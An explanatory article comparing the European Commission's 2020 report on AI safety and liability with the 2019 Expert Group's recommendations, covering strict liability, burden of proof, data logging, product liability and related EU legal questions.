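# How the European Commission's 2020 Report on AI Safety and Liability Used the Findings of Its Expert Group

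## The two reports and the liability law they examined

Civil liability is the part of private law that determines who pays when one person's conduct, property or product harms someone else. In the European Union, most of it is national law, and much of it rests on ideas that long predate computing. Between 2018 and 2020, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, tried to determine whether that law could deal with harm from artificial intelligence, connected devices and robots. This work produced two reports. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the "expert report", contains 34 numbered recommendations, labelled "key findings". The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the "liability report", followed three months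 later, on 19 February, as a companion to the Commission's White Paper on policy options for AI.

### Three routes to compensation

Someone hurt by a car in the EU in 2020 could often claim against three parties, an example the European Commission itself used. The victim typically had a strict-liability claim against the car's owner, which did not depend on the owner having done anything wrong. The victim could also bring a fault-based claim against the driver and, if the car had a defect, a claim against the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, an EU law of 1985. The comparison below follows the Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied a later legislative proposal.

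| | National fault-based liability | National strict liability | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Any wrongdoer | Owner or operator of a technology or activity that the law singles out | Producer or importer, sometimes the seller |
| In the car accident | The driver | The owner | The manufacturer |
| What the victim proves | Damage, fault, and the causal link between them | Damage, and that the risk materialised (the car was involved) | Damage, a defect, and the causal link between them |
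| Harm covered | Whatever national law protects, in some countries including purely financial loss | Varies; for example life, health and property | Death, injury, and damage to consumer property above €500 |

To prove fault, the victim must establish what a careful person would have done and then show that the defendant did something else. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies observed that most civil-law courts require near certainty of fault, while common-law courts require only a probability above 50%. A few countries, including Estonia and Hungary, presume fault and require the defendant to disprove it.

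Strict liability applies whether or not anyone was at fault. From the 19th century onwards, legislators imposed it on trains, motor vehicles, power lines and later nuclear plants, reasoning that whoever exposes others to a risk and benefits from it should bear the cost. Someone injured by a car has to show that the car was involved in the accident, but not why it happened. In return, legislators often cap damages and require insurance. Coverage is uneven. Malta requires proof of fault even for road accidents, Spain requires it when they damage property, and strict liability for operating software hardly existed anywhere in Europe when the experts examined the law.

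The directive is the only one of the three routes that is harmonised across the EU. Under it, victims need not show that the manufacturer was careless, but they must prove that the product lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. Their claims lapse ten years after the product enters circulation. In most member states, the manufacturer is also not liable if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect (the "development risk defence").

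The victim of a car accident rarely has to choose among these defendants. EU law requires owners to insure their vehicles, including self-driving ones, and the insurer pays first. If a defect caused the crash, the insurer can then recover the money from the manufacturer, which has no duty under the directive to carry insurance. The car example therefore makes the system look better than it usually is. For most systems of interacting devices, such as a smart home, the experts found no special liability regime, so a victim has to prove either fault or a defect.

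### Why AI makes claims harder to prove

The experts illustrated opacity with a smoke detector that stays silent during a fire. Bad wiring is visible, but a specialist has to read the code to find bad firmware, and even the specialist may not be able to explain a decision made by a system that has kept learning since it was installed. Opacity mainly makes it harder for the victim to prove causation and fault. The victim has to pay for the analysis in advance without a good idea of the odds, and may drop a sound claim for that reason. The European Commission added, as a further obstacle, that the party the victim wants to sue may hold the algorithm and its data.

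Autonomy causes a different difficulty, because there may be no fault. In one of the experts' examples, a hospital takes every reasonable care with a surgical robot, but the robot injures a patient through a malfunction nobody could have foreseen. If a human doctor had made a comparable mistake, the hospital would have been liable under national rules on employers' responsibility for their helpers. With the robot, the patient could go uncompensated. The experts considered this difference a defect in the law under a principle they called functional equivalence, which holds that victims should not be worse off because a machine did the job.

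When a complex system causes harm, more parties may be at fault. The European Commission later gave the hypothetical example of a city cleaning robot that runs into a baby stroller parked in front of a similarly patterned advertising banner. The vision software may have misread the scene. Its supplier may have failed to provide an update, or the cleaning company may have failed to install it. The employee supervising the fleet may have been inattentive, or someone may have tampered with the sensors. Each explanation implies a different defendant, and the injured family would have to choose one explanation and prove it.

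Updates after sale are a particular problem for the directive, because it fixes the producer's liability when the product enters circulation, and software keeps changing after that. A machine that depends on data can do harm even when it is in perfect order. The European Commission's *Liability for emerging digital technologies* (2018) mentions an autonomous drone that hit a crane in the United Kingdom in June 2017; workers had put up the crane after the drone's data were loaded. If a product is hacked, the victim will probably never identify the hacker, which leaves open whether the owner or the manufacturer should pay for the harm.

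Nearly all of this reasoning was based on hypothetical cases. In 2022 the European Commission still knew of no court judgment in which the problem had arisen, because most of the systems in question had not reached the market. The Commission also said that the special difficulty of proof does not arise where a doctor acts on a diagnosis suggested by software, because a court can examine the doctor's decision.

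### How the expert group came about

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. It asked the Commission to propose legislation on liability for robots and AI and to consider, among other solutions, a legal status for robots as "electronic" persons. The Commission chose to take advice first, and in March 2018 it set up the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies in two formations. The Product Liability Formation would advise on how the directive applied to traditional products and new technologies, and the New Technologies Formation would help develop principles for adapting EU and national law, according to *The European Commission has launched a call for experts*, a notice from CLEPA, the association of European car-parts suppliers.

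On 25 April 2018, while applications were still open, the Commission published a staff working document on liability, intended as "a basis for the work of an Expert Group". The document surveyed the existing rules, worked through cases involving drones, cars and smart homes, and ended with a list of open questions, several of them assigned to the New Technologies Formation.

Under their mandate, the experts could recommend changes to any national or EU law on liability outside contract, but they were to leave aside safety rules and technical standards. The Commission's liability report also covers safety, but its safety chapter is based on other work, mainly an evaluation of the Machinery Directive. Any comparison with the expert report therefore has to concentrate on the liability chapter.

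The New Technologies Formation met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019. It had 16 members from eleven European countries, and one member was also listed under the United States. Two institutions from the other formation, the law firm Cooley and the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, attended as observers. Technical specialists helped the members study autonomous cars, drones, smart homes, healthcare applications, blockchain and algorithmic decisions in finance and other sectors. Their report came out on 21 November 2019 (European Parliament, 2020).

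The experts concluded that national law already gave victims of new technology at least basic protection, and they wanted to fix its gaps. Lawyers writing on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, noted that the experts did not recommend a complete overhaul. Fault-based liability, strict liability and product liability would all remain. Which of them should apply in a given case would depend on the risk, since the experts thought no single rule could suit everything from a delivery robot in the street to a trading algorithm. Their main principle was that loss should fall on whoever controls a risk and benefits from it. Operators of technology that endangers the public would face strict liability, while victims of other technology would get help with proof where it had become unreasonably hard. The experts saw no need for Parliament's idea of electronic persons, because a robot without assets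 cannot pay damages and somebody would have to supply the money anyway.

### What standing the two texts had

The expert report was not binding, and its opening page carries a disclaimer that it "reflects the views only of the authors". The report came before Parliament's legal affairs committee on 9 January 2020. According to *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, an account by the digital security industry association Eurosmart, Dirk Staudenmayer, who headed the contract law unit in the Commission's justice department, told the committee that the report was not the Commission's official line. He added that the Commission had no position yet, but that an initiative on AI would follow in the coming months.

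The liability report appeared less than six weeks later and carries more political weight because it is the Commission's own document, but it was not a legislative proposal. The Commission described its contents as "orientations" offered for discussion and as part of a wider consultation. On the contested points of national liability law, it wrote that it was "seeking views" or "reflecting", and it ended by saying that certain adjustments "could be considered". The Commission was considering the recommendations it repeated in such language but had not adopted them.

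### How to tell what came from the experts

The Commission said its liability chapter drew on the evaluation of the Product Liability Directive, input from the expert groups, and contacts with stakeholders. It also cited the April 2018 staff paper as a first mapping of the problem. These sources all overlap with the expert report.

The staff paper overlaps most with the later reports. Nineteen months before the experts published, Commission officials had already described the new technologies as complex, autonomous, driven by data and open to later change. They had asked whether liability for AI should be strict or fault-based and who should bear the burden of proof, and had raised the possibility of compulsory insurance like that for cars. They had also pointed to aircraft, motor vehicles and nuclear plants as precedents for strict liability, and the 2020 liability report uses the same three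 examples. The experts took the term "emerging digital technologies" from the staff paper, which they cited repeatedly. Similarities between the experts' report and the 2020 liability report may therefore come from the staff paper.

The European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC*, published in May 2018, had already asked whether software counts as a product, what "putting into circulation" means, how a victim can prove a defect in a complex device, and whether the development risk defence still made sense. When asked whether the product liability directive needed adapting for products such as self-learning devices, 26 of 48 consumer respondents said yes, compared with 10 of 40 producers. Nearly half of the producers did not know. The Commission therefore had the questions, and a fair idea of who would object to which answer, before the New Technologies Formation first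 met.

The influence of the Product Liability Formation is harder to check. The Commission mentioned it in a footnote but cited a report only from the other half of the group, the New Technologies Formation. The Product Liability Formation's advice could therefore have shaped the text without being cited.

Citations are therefore the best evidence. The liability chapter names the expert report in three passages, on strict liability for risky applications, missing data logs, and easing the burden of proof. A fourth reference, in a footnote to the conclusion, supports a passage that follows the experts almost phrase by phrase. The experts wrote that the new technologies "may make it more difficult to offer these victims a claim for compensation", that the allocation of liability might be "unfair or inefficient", and that adjustments "need to be made" to correct this. The Commission clearly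 borrowed this passage, keeping the sequence and most of the words, but it softened the last phrase to "could be considered". The footnote also credits a recommendation by a separate advisory body, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. Citations also cannot show whether the experts changed the Commission's mind or supported a view it already held.

Some ideas in the liability report resemble the expert report but carry no citation. The resemblance is weak evidence of the experts' influence if the idea was already in the Commission's own 2018 papers. Otherwise, the experts are a likely source, though seldom the only one. Opacity, for example, is not among the characteristics that officials listed in April 2018, but it is prominent in the expert report and appears again in the liability report. But the Commission's April 2019 communication on trustworthy AI, published seven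 months before the expert report, had already discussed the need to understand how algorithms reach their decisions.

The Commission wrote that it was concentrating on the key issues identified so far, without claiming to be exhaustive. If it left out one of the expert group's 34 findings, it may have rejected the idea, postponed it, or regarded it as a matter for national legislators.

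## National liability rules: what the Commission took from the experts

The Commission named the expert report in three passages, all on national liability law. There it turned the experts' recommendations into questions for consultation. It kept the problems they had identified but often left out the details of their solutions, and in two places it went further than they had.

### Strict liability for operating risky technology

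In finding 9, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies said that strict liability suits technology that people operate outside private spaces and that "may typically cause significant harm". How significant the harm is depends on how often it could happen and how bad it could be. The experts did not think a technology deserves strict liability just because it is new. They reasoned that victims of similar dangers should get similar treatment, so the operator of a machine about as dangerous as a car should face the same kind of liability as a car owner. For the time being, they had in mind vehicles, drones and other things that move in public, including delivery and cleaning robots above a certain weight and speed, though they gave no figures for either.

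Smart-home appliances would typically fall outside the rule. Surgical and industrial robots that stay in one place might also fall outside it, because few people come near them and those people usually have other protection, such as a patient's contract with the hospital or a workers' compensation scheme. This reasoning doesn't apply once a machine leaves the premises. In one of the experts' examples, faulty sensors send a factory's transport robot into the street, where it runs into a passer-by. The passer-by should be able to claim from the factory without proving that anyone was careless.

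The experts argued at length over whether the owner or the producer should be liable. Once software drives the vehicle, malfunctions will cause most accidents, and the producer is better placed to prevent them. But the owner still decides when and where to use the vehicle, and would pay for the producer's insurance through the purchase price. The experts avoided the choice by making the "operator" liable, meaning the person who controls the risk and benefits from the operation (finding 10).

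A self-driving car can have two operators. The "frontend operator" is the owner who decides where the car goes, and the "backend operator" is the company that keeps supplying its maps, navigation and software updates. Under finding 11, whichever has more control over the risk should be liable. The experts expected this to be the frontend operator very often, but they suggested that for highly automated cars, legislators could make the provider that enters the vehicle in the national register liable. In finding 12, the experts added that some existing defences may need revision because they assume a human driver is in control.

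The European Commission kept the experts' core point, crediting them with the view that some autonomous devices and services have a "specific risk profile" because they may seriously harm life, health and property and expose the public at large to risk. Its examples of devices were fully autonomous vehicles, drones and package delivery robots. It dropped the experts' weight and speed thresholds, their distinction between frontend and backend operators, and their point about defences. On who should be liable, it wrote only that the effect of that choice on the development and uptake of AI "would need to be carefully assessed". The experts had already considered the fear that liability discourages innovation, and answered that unsettled liability discourages it even more, whereas a clear statute limits the risk and helps make it insurable.

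The Commission also extended the category to "AI-based services with similar risks", such as managing traffic and power distribution. This was a substantive change, because a test of weight and speed cannot cover software that directs other people's vehicles. The Commission introduced the passage with "According to the Report", so readers would assume the examples came from the experts, but the expert report contains neither. The closest passages in it are about self-driving cars that receive wrong signals from road infrastructure and the strict liability that already exists for power lines. The Commission either added the two services itself or took them from another source.

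The Commission then asked for views on "whether and to what extent" such applications need strict liability, and on whether to combine it with compulsory insurance, as EU law does for cars. In finding 33, the experts supported compulsory insurance for frequent or severe risks that operators probably could not cover themselves, but they warned against automatically requiring it for an activity. Insurers may refuse to cover a technology with no claims history, and a duty to insure would then keep the technology off the market. The Commission asked about an obligation to take out "available" insurance, a word consistent with this warning. It did not mention the experts' possible remedies of capping liability or accepting other forms of financial security.

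### The burden of proof

Under Finding 24, breaking a safety rule should reverse the burden of proving causation, fault or the existence of a defect if the damage is of the kind the rule was meant to prevent. The experts give the example of a household with a water kettle connected to the internet. A hacker enters the household's Wi-Fi through a security gap typical of connected appliances and causes damage. If the victim can show that the kettle fell short of a legal cybersecurity standard, its producer would have to prove that a different device was responsible. Only rules adopted by lawmakers would have this effect, not technical standards that develop in practice.

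The experts also considered the opposite rule, under which a company that complied with safety rules would be presumed not to be at fault or not to have caused the harm. They rejected it because it would not help victims prove their claims, and because the technology changes too fast for compliance alone to justify such a presumption. Providers have to watch for new threats and respond to them sooner than any rulemaker could.

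The Commission reported finding 24 fairly closely, as an example of how national laws could make proof easier. It wrote that if an operator breaks cybersecurity or other safety obligations set by law, "a change to the burden of proof" on fault and causation "could apply". The experts had written that a breach "should lead to a reversal". The Commission also left out their condition that the damage must be of the kind the rule was meant to prevent. Without that condition, an operator could face a reversed burden over a breach that had nothing to do with the accident. The omission may just result from summarising. The Commission did not mention the alternative that the experts had rejected.

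The Commission asked whether "an appropriate EU initiative" should ease or reverse the burden of proof in national law for damage caused by AI. The experts had been more hesitant about EU action. They said harmonised rules on proof could reduce differences between countries, but they offered only guidance on causation because "promoting any specific measure" might interfere with national rules of procedure.

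That guidance is in findings 25 and 26. Victims should generally still have to prove what caused their harm, but a court may lighten the burden after weighing factors such as how likely it is that the technology contributed to the harm, whether it had a known defect, whether anyone can reconstruct and understand what it did, who has access to the data, and how serious the harm is. European courts already do something similar in other fields. In an English case of 1863 that the experts cited, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a pedestrian, who did not have to prove negligence because such accidents do not normally happen without it. The experts went further on fault. Once the victim has proved that the technology caused the harm, finding 27 would reverse the burden of proving fault if establishing the standard of care and showing a breach of it would be disproportionately difficult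 and costly.

The Commission wrote that it was "reflecting" on whether to adapt the burden of proving causation and fault for "all other AI applications", the large majority, which lack the specific risk profile. It listed none of the factors in finding 26 and included no equivalent of the test of disproportionate difficulty. It also separated risky applications from the rest more sharply than the experts did. They did not limit their rules on proof to less risky technology, and they expected victims of risky technology to be able to bring a fault claim alongside a strict-liability claim.

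The Commission's question about the burden of proof in national law was more prominent than its question about strict liability for operators. The White Paper's summary of the liability report includes the burden of proof question but does not mention strict liability for operators.

### Missing data logs

The experts saw one advantage in digital technology, its ability to record what it does. Finding 20 would oblige producers to build in logging where the data are typically essential for establishing whether a risk of the technology materialised, and where logging is proportionate, given its cost, the danger and the effect on other people's rights. Self-driving cars would need it because they are already expensive and accidents are frequent and serious. A talking doll with AI would not, because logging would record a child's conversations and stronger security would protect better against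 hackers. Logging would have to comply with data protection law and respect trade secrets (finding 21).

Under finding 22, if data that should have been logged are missing, or the defendant refuses the victim reasonable access to them, the court should presume that the data would have proved the victim's point, unless the defendant shows otherwise. The experts give the example of two self-driving cars that exchange radio signals to settle which enters a lane first, and then collide. If the owner of one car refuses to hand over its log, the court presumes that this car signalled the other to go ahead and then went first itself. If the car never recorded the exchange, its owner may have to pay the victim but can recover the money from the producer (finding 23).

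The liability report covers the experts' findings on logging in half a sentence. While considering the burden of proof for less risky AI, the Commission wrote that "one of the issues flagged" by the experts was that a potentially liable party may not have logged the relevant data or may be unwilling to share them. It described both situations accurately but did not mention a duty to log, a presumption or a claim against the producer.

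The White Paper's record-keeping proposal is poor evidence that the Commission had taken up the experts' idea of logging by design. For high-risk AI, the Commission proposed requirements to keep records of how developers had programmed, trained and tested a system, and in some cases to keep the data sets themselves. Such records would show, for example, how a car learned to recognise pedestrians, whereas the experts wanted a record of what the car did just before a collision. The White Paper's records would be available on request, in particular to authorities carrying out tests or inspections, and a gap in them would not create a presumption in a victim's favour. The Commission also based the White Paper's requirements partly on the ethics guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group on AI.

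### Where the Commission's conclusion came from

The Commission adapted the closing passage of its liability report from page 3 of the expert report, and also borrowed from page 32 without citing it. There the experts wrote that liability law can in principle cope with the new technologies, but that the "dimension and combined effect" of individually gradual changes amounts to disruption. The Commission repeated the point about coping and the phrase "dimension and combined effect", but left out the claim of disruption. It also added that any adjustments should follow "a targeted, risk-based approach", which resembles the experts' rejection of a single rule for all risks (finding 4).

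The other source the Commission's footnote cites for this point is recommendation 27.2 of the High-Level Expert Group on AI. According to Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU high level working group on AI*, that group published its policy recommendations on 26 June 2019, almost five months before the expert report appeared.

### Two tests of risk

The White Paper, which the Commission published on the same day as the liability report, set a different test of risk. An AI application would be "high-risk" if it belonged to a listed sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and the particular use was also risky. Some uses, such as recruitment and remote biometric identification, would count as high-risk in any sector. High-risk systems would have to meet requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. The liability report's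 "specific risk profile" depends on physical danger to the public and concerns who pays after an accident.

The table applies both tests to five cases. For strict liability, the Commission named only the delivery robot. In the White Paper, it gave clear answers only for the recruitment software and the appointment software. The other answers follow from the experts' reasoning or the White Paper's criteria.

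| Application | Candidate for strict liability? | High-risk under the White Paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Package delivery robot | Yes | Probably, as part of transport |
| Street-cleaning robot | Yes, if heavy and fast enough | Only if its sector is on the list |
| Surgical robot | Probably not | Probably, as part of healthcare |
| Recruitment software | No | Yes |
| Hospital appointment software | No | Normally not |

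The Commission noted in the White Paper that EU laws may categorise risks differently by area. It did not explain how its own two tests were related.

### A delivery robot injures a pedestrian

The experts' most detailed example shows how much these choices matter. A retailer's small delivery robot injures a pedestrian, and nobody can establish why. The robot may have been defective from the start, the retailer may have failed to install an update, or an employee may have overloaded it. A hacker may also have manipulated the robot, teenagers may have jumped on it, or a roof tile may have fallen. To use invented figures, an investigator might put the probability of the missed update at 35%, overloading at 30%, an original defect at 15%, the hacker at 10%, and the teenagers and the tile at 5% each.

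Under ordinary fault rules, the pedestrian has to prove what the retailer did wrong and that this caused her injury. No single explanation is more than 50% likely, so a court that insists on proof of a particular lapse will reject her claim, even in a common-law country. If she can prove that the employee overloaded the robot, some countries make the retailer pay without further conditions, but a German retailer can avoid liability by showing that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. If the robot was defective from the start, she would have to sue the producer instead. She would do better in a country with a general rule of strict liability for dangerous activities, if its courts applied the rule to a small robot.

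The experts' scheme gives her two ways to claim compensation. If the robot is heavy and fast enough for strict liability to apply, she only has to show that its operation injured her. The operator, probably the retailer, then pays and can try to recover the money from the producer if the robot was defective. The exact cause would matter to her only if the law kept a defence for outside interference, such as hacking.

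If the robot is too small or slow, finding 26 allows the court to add up the likelihoods of the causes for which the retailer is responsible. The missed update and the overloading come to 65%, clearly more than the rest, so the retailer would have to prove that neither caused the accident. She would still need to prove fault, but finding 27 could reverse that burden too. If the robot should have recorded its load and the data are missing, the court would presume that it was overloaded.

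Under the Commission's options, the robot belongs to the risky group whatever its size, because the Commission listed package delivery robots and dropped the thresholds. If legislators adopted strict liability, the pedestrian would not have to prove fault, and compulsory insurance might guarantee payment. But the Commission did not say whether she should claim from the retailer or from the company running the robot's software. If legislators did not adopt strict liability, she would depend on some easing of the burden of proof. The Commission did not say how much evidence she would need before the burden shifted.

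### Objections to the experts' scheme

Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, objected to both the division by risk and the reliance on rules of evidence. They called the definition of high risk circular, because the experts never said how severe or frequent harm has to be. Data on the safety of new technology are scarce, and its risks change as users adapt it and producers update it. If courts had to apply the test, a doctor using diagnostic software might learn which standard of liability applied only after an accident.

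Bertolini and Episcopo also thought the experts' criteria identified the wrong dangers. A smart-home application can burn down a private house and kill the guests in it, and trading or diagnostic software can do severe harm without moving. A rule based on movement might encourage factories to buy fixed robots when mobile ones would be better. They saw no reason to reserve strict liability for severe harm either, since people with small losses are the least likely to sue if they have to prove fault.

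The experts had answers to some of these objections. They wanted legislators to decide in advance which operator is liable in which circumstances, and a statute that lists delivery robots leaves less doubt than a judge applying a general test of risk. Bertolini and Episcopo replied that a complete list would make the general test superfluous, and that it would still be unclear which unlisted applications fell under the special rules for low-risk AI. The experts focused on physical danger in public because they wanted to extend existing strict liability, which typically covers injury and property damage but not purely financial loss. This explains why they left out trading software, but it is a weak answer to the example of the house fire. The Commission had already moved away from the idea that dangerous AI must be a moving object by including traffic management and power distribution. But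 its category had no threshold of weight or speed, which made it even less precise than the experts'.

The critics' best point on evidence is that a producer can avoid the presumption by handing over all its logged data, leaving the victim to pay an engineer to interpret it. That cost may deter victims with small claims from suing. Proving that a product broke a safety rule can be just as expensive, and Bertolini and Episcopo argued that a proven breach should make the company liable without further inquiry. They also expected vague conditions such as "disproportionate difficulties" to produce different results in different countries. They preferred separate rules for each class of technology, with strict liability for one clearly identified party, and suggested that victims might not have to prove defect or causation at all.

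The experts had foreseen part of the problem with logs. They wanted victims to receive the logged data in readable form, and finding 26 lets a court consider who can interpret it. But the judge decides the outcome, and the victim may have to pay for expert advice before knowing whether the burden of proof will shift. The experts kept the burden of proving causation on the victim as a general rule because they considered this fair to both sides, and they preferred to build on methods national courts already used. The Commission's questions about the burden of proof followed this approach, so the critics' objection about cost also applies to those questions.

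## Product liability and the recommendations the Commission left out

The Commission raised nearly the same points about product liability as the experts did, but it did not cite them. Its own 2018 evaluation of the Product Liability Directive had already raised most of these points, so the overlap alone is weak evidence of influence. The Commission's liability chapter contains nothing that corresponds to the experts' findings on several other subjects. The table sorts the findings by how the Commission treated each subject in 2020, regardless of where it got the idea.

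| Finding | What the experts recommended | The Commission's treatment in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Treat digital products like physical ones | Softer form |
| 14 | Hold producers liable for later defects while they control updates | Softer form |
| 14 | No development risk defence | Left open |
| 15 | Reverse the proof of defect where it is disproportionately hard | Left open |
| 16 | Operators must choose, monitor and maintain systems with care | Not mentioned as general duties |
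| 17 | Producers must inform operators and monitor products after sale | Softer form, in the safety chapter |
| 18, 19 | Operators answer for machines as they do for human helpers | Not mentioned |
| 29–31 | Joint liability for firms that supply one combined system | Not mentioned |
| 32 | Liability for damage to data in four situations | Not mentioned |
| 34 | Funds for victims who cannot collect what they are owed | Not mentioned |
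| 8 | No legal personality for AI | Not mentioned |

### Software, updates and the producer's defences

The 1985 directive covers movable objects and electricity, and lawyers disagree about whether software is a product. Firmware inside a machine is easier to classify as a product than an app the buyer downloads separately. In finding 13, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wanted strict liability to cover defective products and components in tangible or digital form. Digital content now performs many of the functions that physical objects performed in 1985. The experts thought the original reasons for strict liability still applied, including preventing injuries and spreading their cost across all buyers.

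The European Commission accepted that software running a physical product could count as part of that product, but found some stand-alone software "more difficult to classify". It wrote that the scope of the Product Liability Directive "could be further clarified" so that victims can always get compensation for products made defective by software. This clarification would cover a robotic lawnmower with bad code, but it does not settle whether a program on its own is a product, a question the expert group had answered.

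Suppose a manufacturer sells a safe heating controller and two years later sends out an update that makes it overheat. Under the 1985 directive, the manufacturer can argue that the defect did not exist when the controller entered circulation. Finding 14 would remove that defence as long as the producer still controlled the updates. The experts also considered producers who fail to supply a safety update they owe users. They noted that the EU had only recently made sellers responsible, under contract law, for updates that consumers can reasonably expect.

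The Commission suggested that the notion of "putting into circulation" "could be revisited", because products may change after sale. It asked under what conditions a product's self-learning should prolong the producer's liability, but did not say that control over updates should decide this. Its liability chapter discusses missing updates only where the victim fails to install one, which could count as contributory negligence and reduce the compensation.

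In finding 14 the experts also rejected the development risk defence, which covers undiscoverable defects. In their narrower explanation, the producer should lose the defence only where it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur, as with a machine that keeps learning after sale.

The Commission expected that producers might use this defence more often, but it did not propose removing it, though there were precedents for doing so. According to the European Commission's *Report on the Application of the Council Directive* (2018), five countries had already restricted the defence. Finland and Luxembourg denied it to producers in every sector, Hungary and Spain for medicines, and France for products of the human body.

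Under Finding 15, the producer would have to disprove a defect if the victim has shown that the technology caused the harm and it is disproportionately difficult or costly to establish how safe the product should have been, or that it fell short. The experts reasoned that the producer may find the relevant facts much easier to prove. The Commission wrote only that there may be "reasons to contemplate" easier proof under the directive, since the directive relies on national rules of evidence. It mentioned neither reversing the burden of proof nor a test for when victims should get help.

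### How far the 2018 evaluation explains these passages

The evaluation can explain why all these passages cover the subjects they do. In its 2018 report, the European Commission had already concluded that the concepts of product, producer, defect, damage and burden of proof needed clarifying. It planned to issue guidance, and the legal commentary website Mondaq reported that the Commission would also update some of these terms if necessary while keeping strict liability intact.

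The evaluation is a weaker explanation for the Commission's interest in easing the burden of proof. In 2018 the Commission said that proving the link between defect and damage was the hardest step for consumers, but that this requirement "cannot be set aside". It noted that the EU's Court of Justice had already helped victims by accepting national rules that let judges rely on strong factual evidence where science is inconclusive, and by allowing judges to treat a pacemaker as defective because its production series had a potential defect. The Commission could ease the burden further and still keep the requirement, but in 2018 it spoke only of clarification, so the experts may have changed its position on this point.

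The other half of the expert group may have done so too. Christiane Wendehorst, a member of the New Technologies Formation, wrote in the 2022 book chapter *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that stakeholders largely dominated the Product Liability Formation and that it never published an official report. She also described her own formation's report as one basis for the Commission's.

The evaluation could not provide answers about AI. The consultants who worked on it found 798 product liability claims from 2000 to 2016, but only one court case specifically about emerging digital technology, which concerned a data storage unit in Bulgaria. The Commission said it could not reach a definitive conclusion on new technologies. Eighteen months later the experts proposed definite rules, but in 2020 the Commission still stayed closer to its own earlier questions than to those rules. In its *Explanatory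 Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022), which accompanied a later proposal, the Commission wrote that the White Paper, the liability report and the expert report had "further analysed" the directive's digital shortcomings. This suggests that the experts developed an existing line of work.

### Duties of care and the safety chapter

Operators would still owe ordinary duties of care where strict liability applied. Under finding 16, they would have to choose the right system for the task, monitor it and maintain it. In one of the experts' examples, a retailer keeps flying delivery drones in a foreseeable storm, and one of them falls on a passer-by. The retailer is at fault for not grounding the drones, whether or not it is also strictly liable.

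Finding 17 would require producers to design and describe their products so that operators can meet these duties, and to keep monitoring the products after sale. The experts imagined an autopilot whose new AI component could, in very rare circumstances, crash the plane unless the pilot disabled it. The manufacturer must alert the airline to the risk, and the airline must then train its pilots.

The Commission covered part of finding 17 in its safety chapter. It noted that producers already have to provide instructions and warnings, and to act when they become aware of a risk. It also considered stricter rules on instructions and a new risk assessment for products that change significantly during their lifetime. These ideas build on existing safety law, and the Commission did not credit the experts with them. Authorities enforce safety law, whereas the experts wanted a victim to be able to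 sue a producer that had failed to monitor its product.

Finding 16 has no real equivalent in either chapter. The Commission did not propose a general duty to choose, monitor and maintain AI systems properly. It did want users who modify a product to take responsibility for its safety, and it said that clear cybersecurity obligations would show operators how to avoid liability.

### Findings with no counterpart

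The Commission did not claim to be exhaustive, so its silence on the remaining findings does not mean it rejected them. In several cases it described a problem the experts had identified but left out their solution.

Joint liability is one of the recommendations the Commission left out. In the experts' example, burglars break into a house and the smart alarm fails to alert the police. One company made the alarm, another made the smart-home system and a third runs the platform that connects them. The owner can show that one of the three is at fault, but not which one. Under finding 29, she could claim her whole loss from any of them, because they cooperate under contract to provide a single "commercial and technological unit".

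A court would identify such a unit by considering joint marketing, technical interdependence and how exclusive the combination is (finding 30). The internet provider would normally fall outside it, since the system works with any connection. The experts feared that companies might otherwise split their systems into separate components to blur responsibility. They also thought the companies were best placed to control how the parts interact and to agree in advance on who pays.

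Finding 31 extends the idea to claims between the companies at fault. Suppose an outside installer is 40% responsible for a €10,000 loss and has paid the owner in full. The installer could recover the other €6,000 from any one member of the unit, without working out how the three should divide it. The Commission acknowledged that the number of companies involved makes it hard to identify who is liable, but it sought views on only one remedy, an easier burden of proof.

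The report also omits damage to data, although "damage" was one of the terms the Commission had wanted to clarify in 2018. Someone who carelessly wrecks a neighbour's computer is liable for the hard disk. But if he wrecks a cloud company's server, a person who stored her photographs there may have no claim against him, because she did not own the server. Finding 32 would allow liability where a contract provides for it, where the damage interferes with a property right in the storage medium or a similar protected interest, where the conduct breaks criminal law or a rule meant to prevent such damage, or where someone intends the harm. The experts did not treat data exactly like physical property, because people constantly alter data that others control and a general ban on doing so could expose almost anyone to claims.

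The experts saw no need for new compensation funds if the liability rules worked, but where insurance is compulsory, they wanted a fund to pay victims of uninsured or unidentified technology, as already happens with cars (finding 34). They also suggested treating people seriously injured through hacking like victims of violent crime, who can receive compensation even if nobody finds the offender. The Commission asked about compulsory insurance but not about what happens when an operator has none.

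The omission of finding 8, on electronic personhood, matters least because the experts were advising against a new rule. They argued that existing people or companies can generally be held responsible for the risks of even fully autonomous machines. Making a car liable in its own name would in effect cap compensation at the car's assets, and victims would then try to claim from the people behind it. The experts took no position on whether an AI could, for example, sit on a company's board. The Commission did not mention electronic personhood in its liability chapter, and under all the options it discussed, a person or company would pay.

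### The patient and the surgical robot

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for harm caused by its helpers, on conditions that differ between countries. Austrian tort law, for example, requires that the helper was unfit for the task or that the employer knew the helper was dangerous. Finding 18 would extend each country's rule for human helpers to machines that do their work. A company could no longer escape liability by replacing a person with a machine, though victims in countries with restrictive rules would gain less.

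Since a machine cannot be careless, a court needs another standard for judging its performance. Finding 19 starts with what the law expects of a human. A surgical robot that makes a cut twice as long as a surgeon would have made clearly falls below that standard. Once machines outperform people, the comparison shifts to other technology that the operator could be expected to use. If a robot's cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robot's, the question is whether the hospital should have bought a better robot, just as it would be for an outdated X-ray machine. The experts discussed this standard at length without reaching a final conclusion, but presented it as the most convincing answer.

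The Commission accepted the principle behind finding 18. It wrote that victims of AI should not have less protection than victims of similar products and services, and that it would be unclear how to show "the fault of an AI acting autonomously". It did not mention vicarious liability as a solution.

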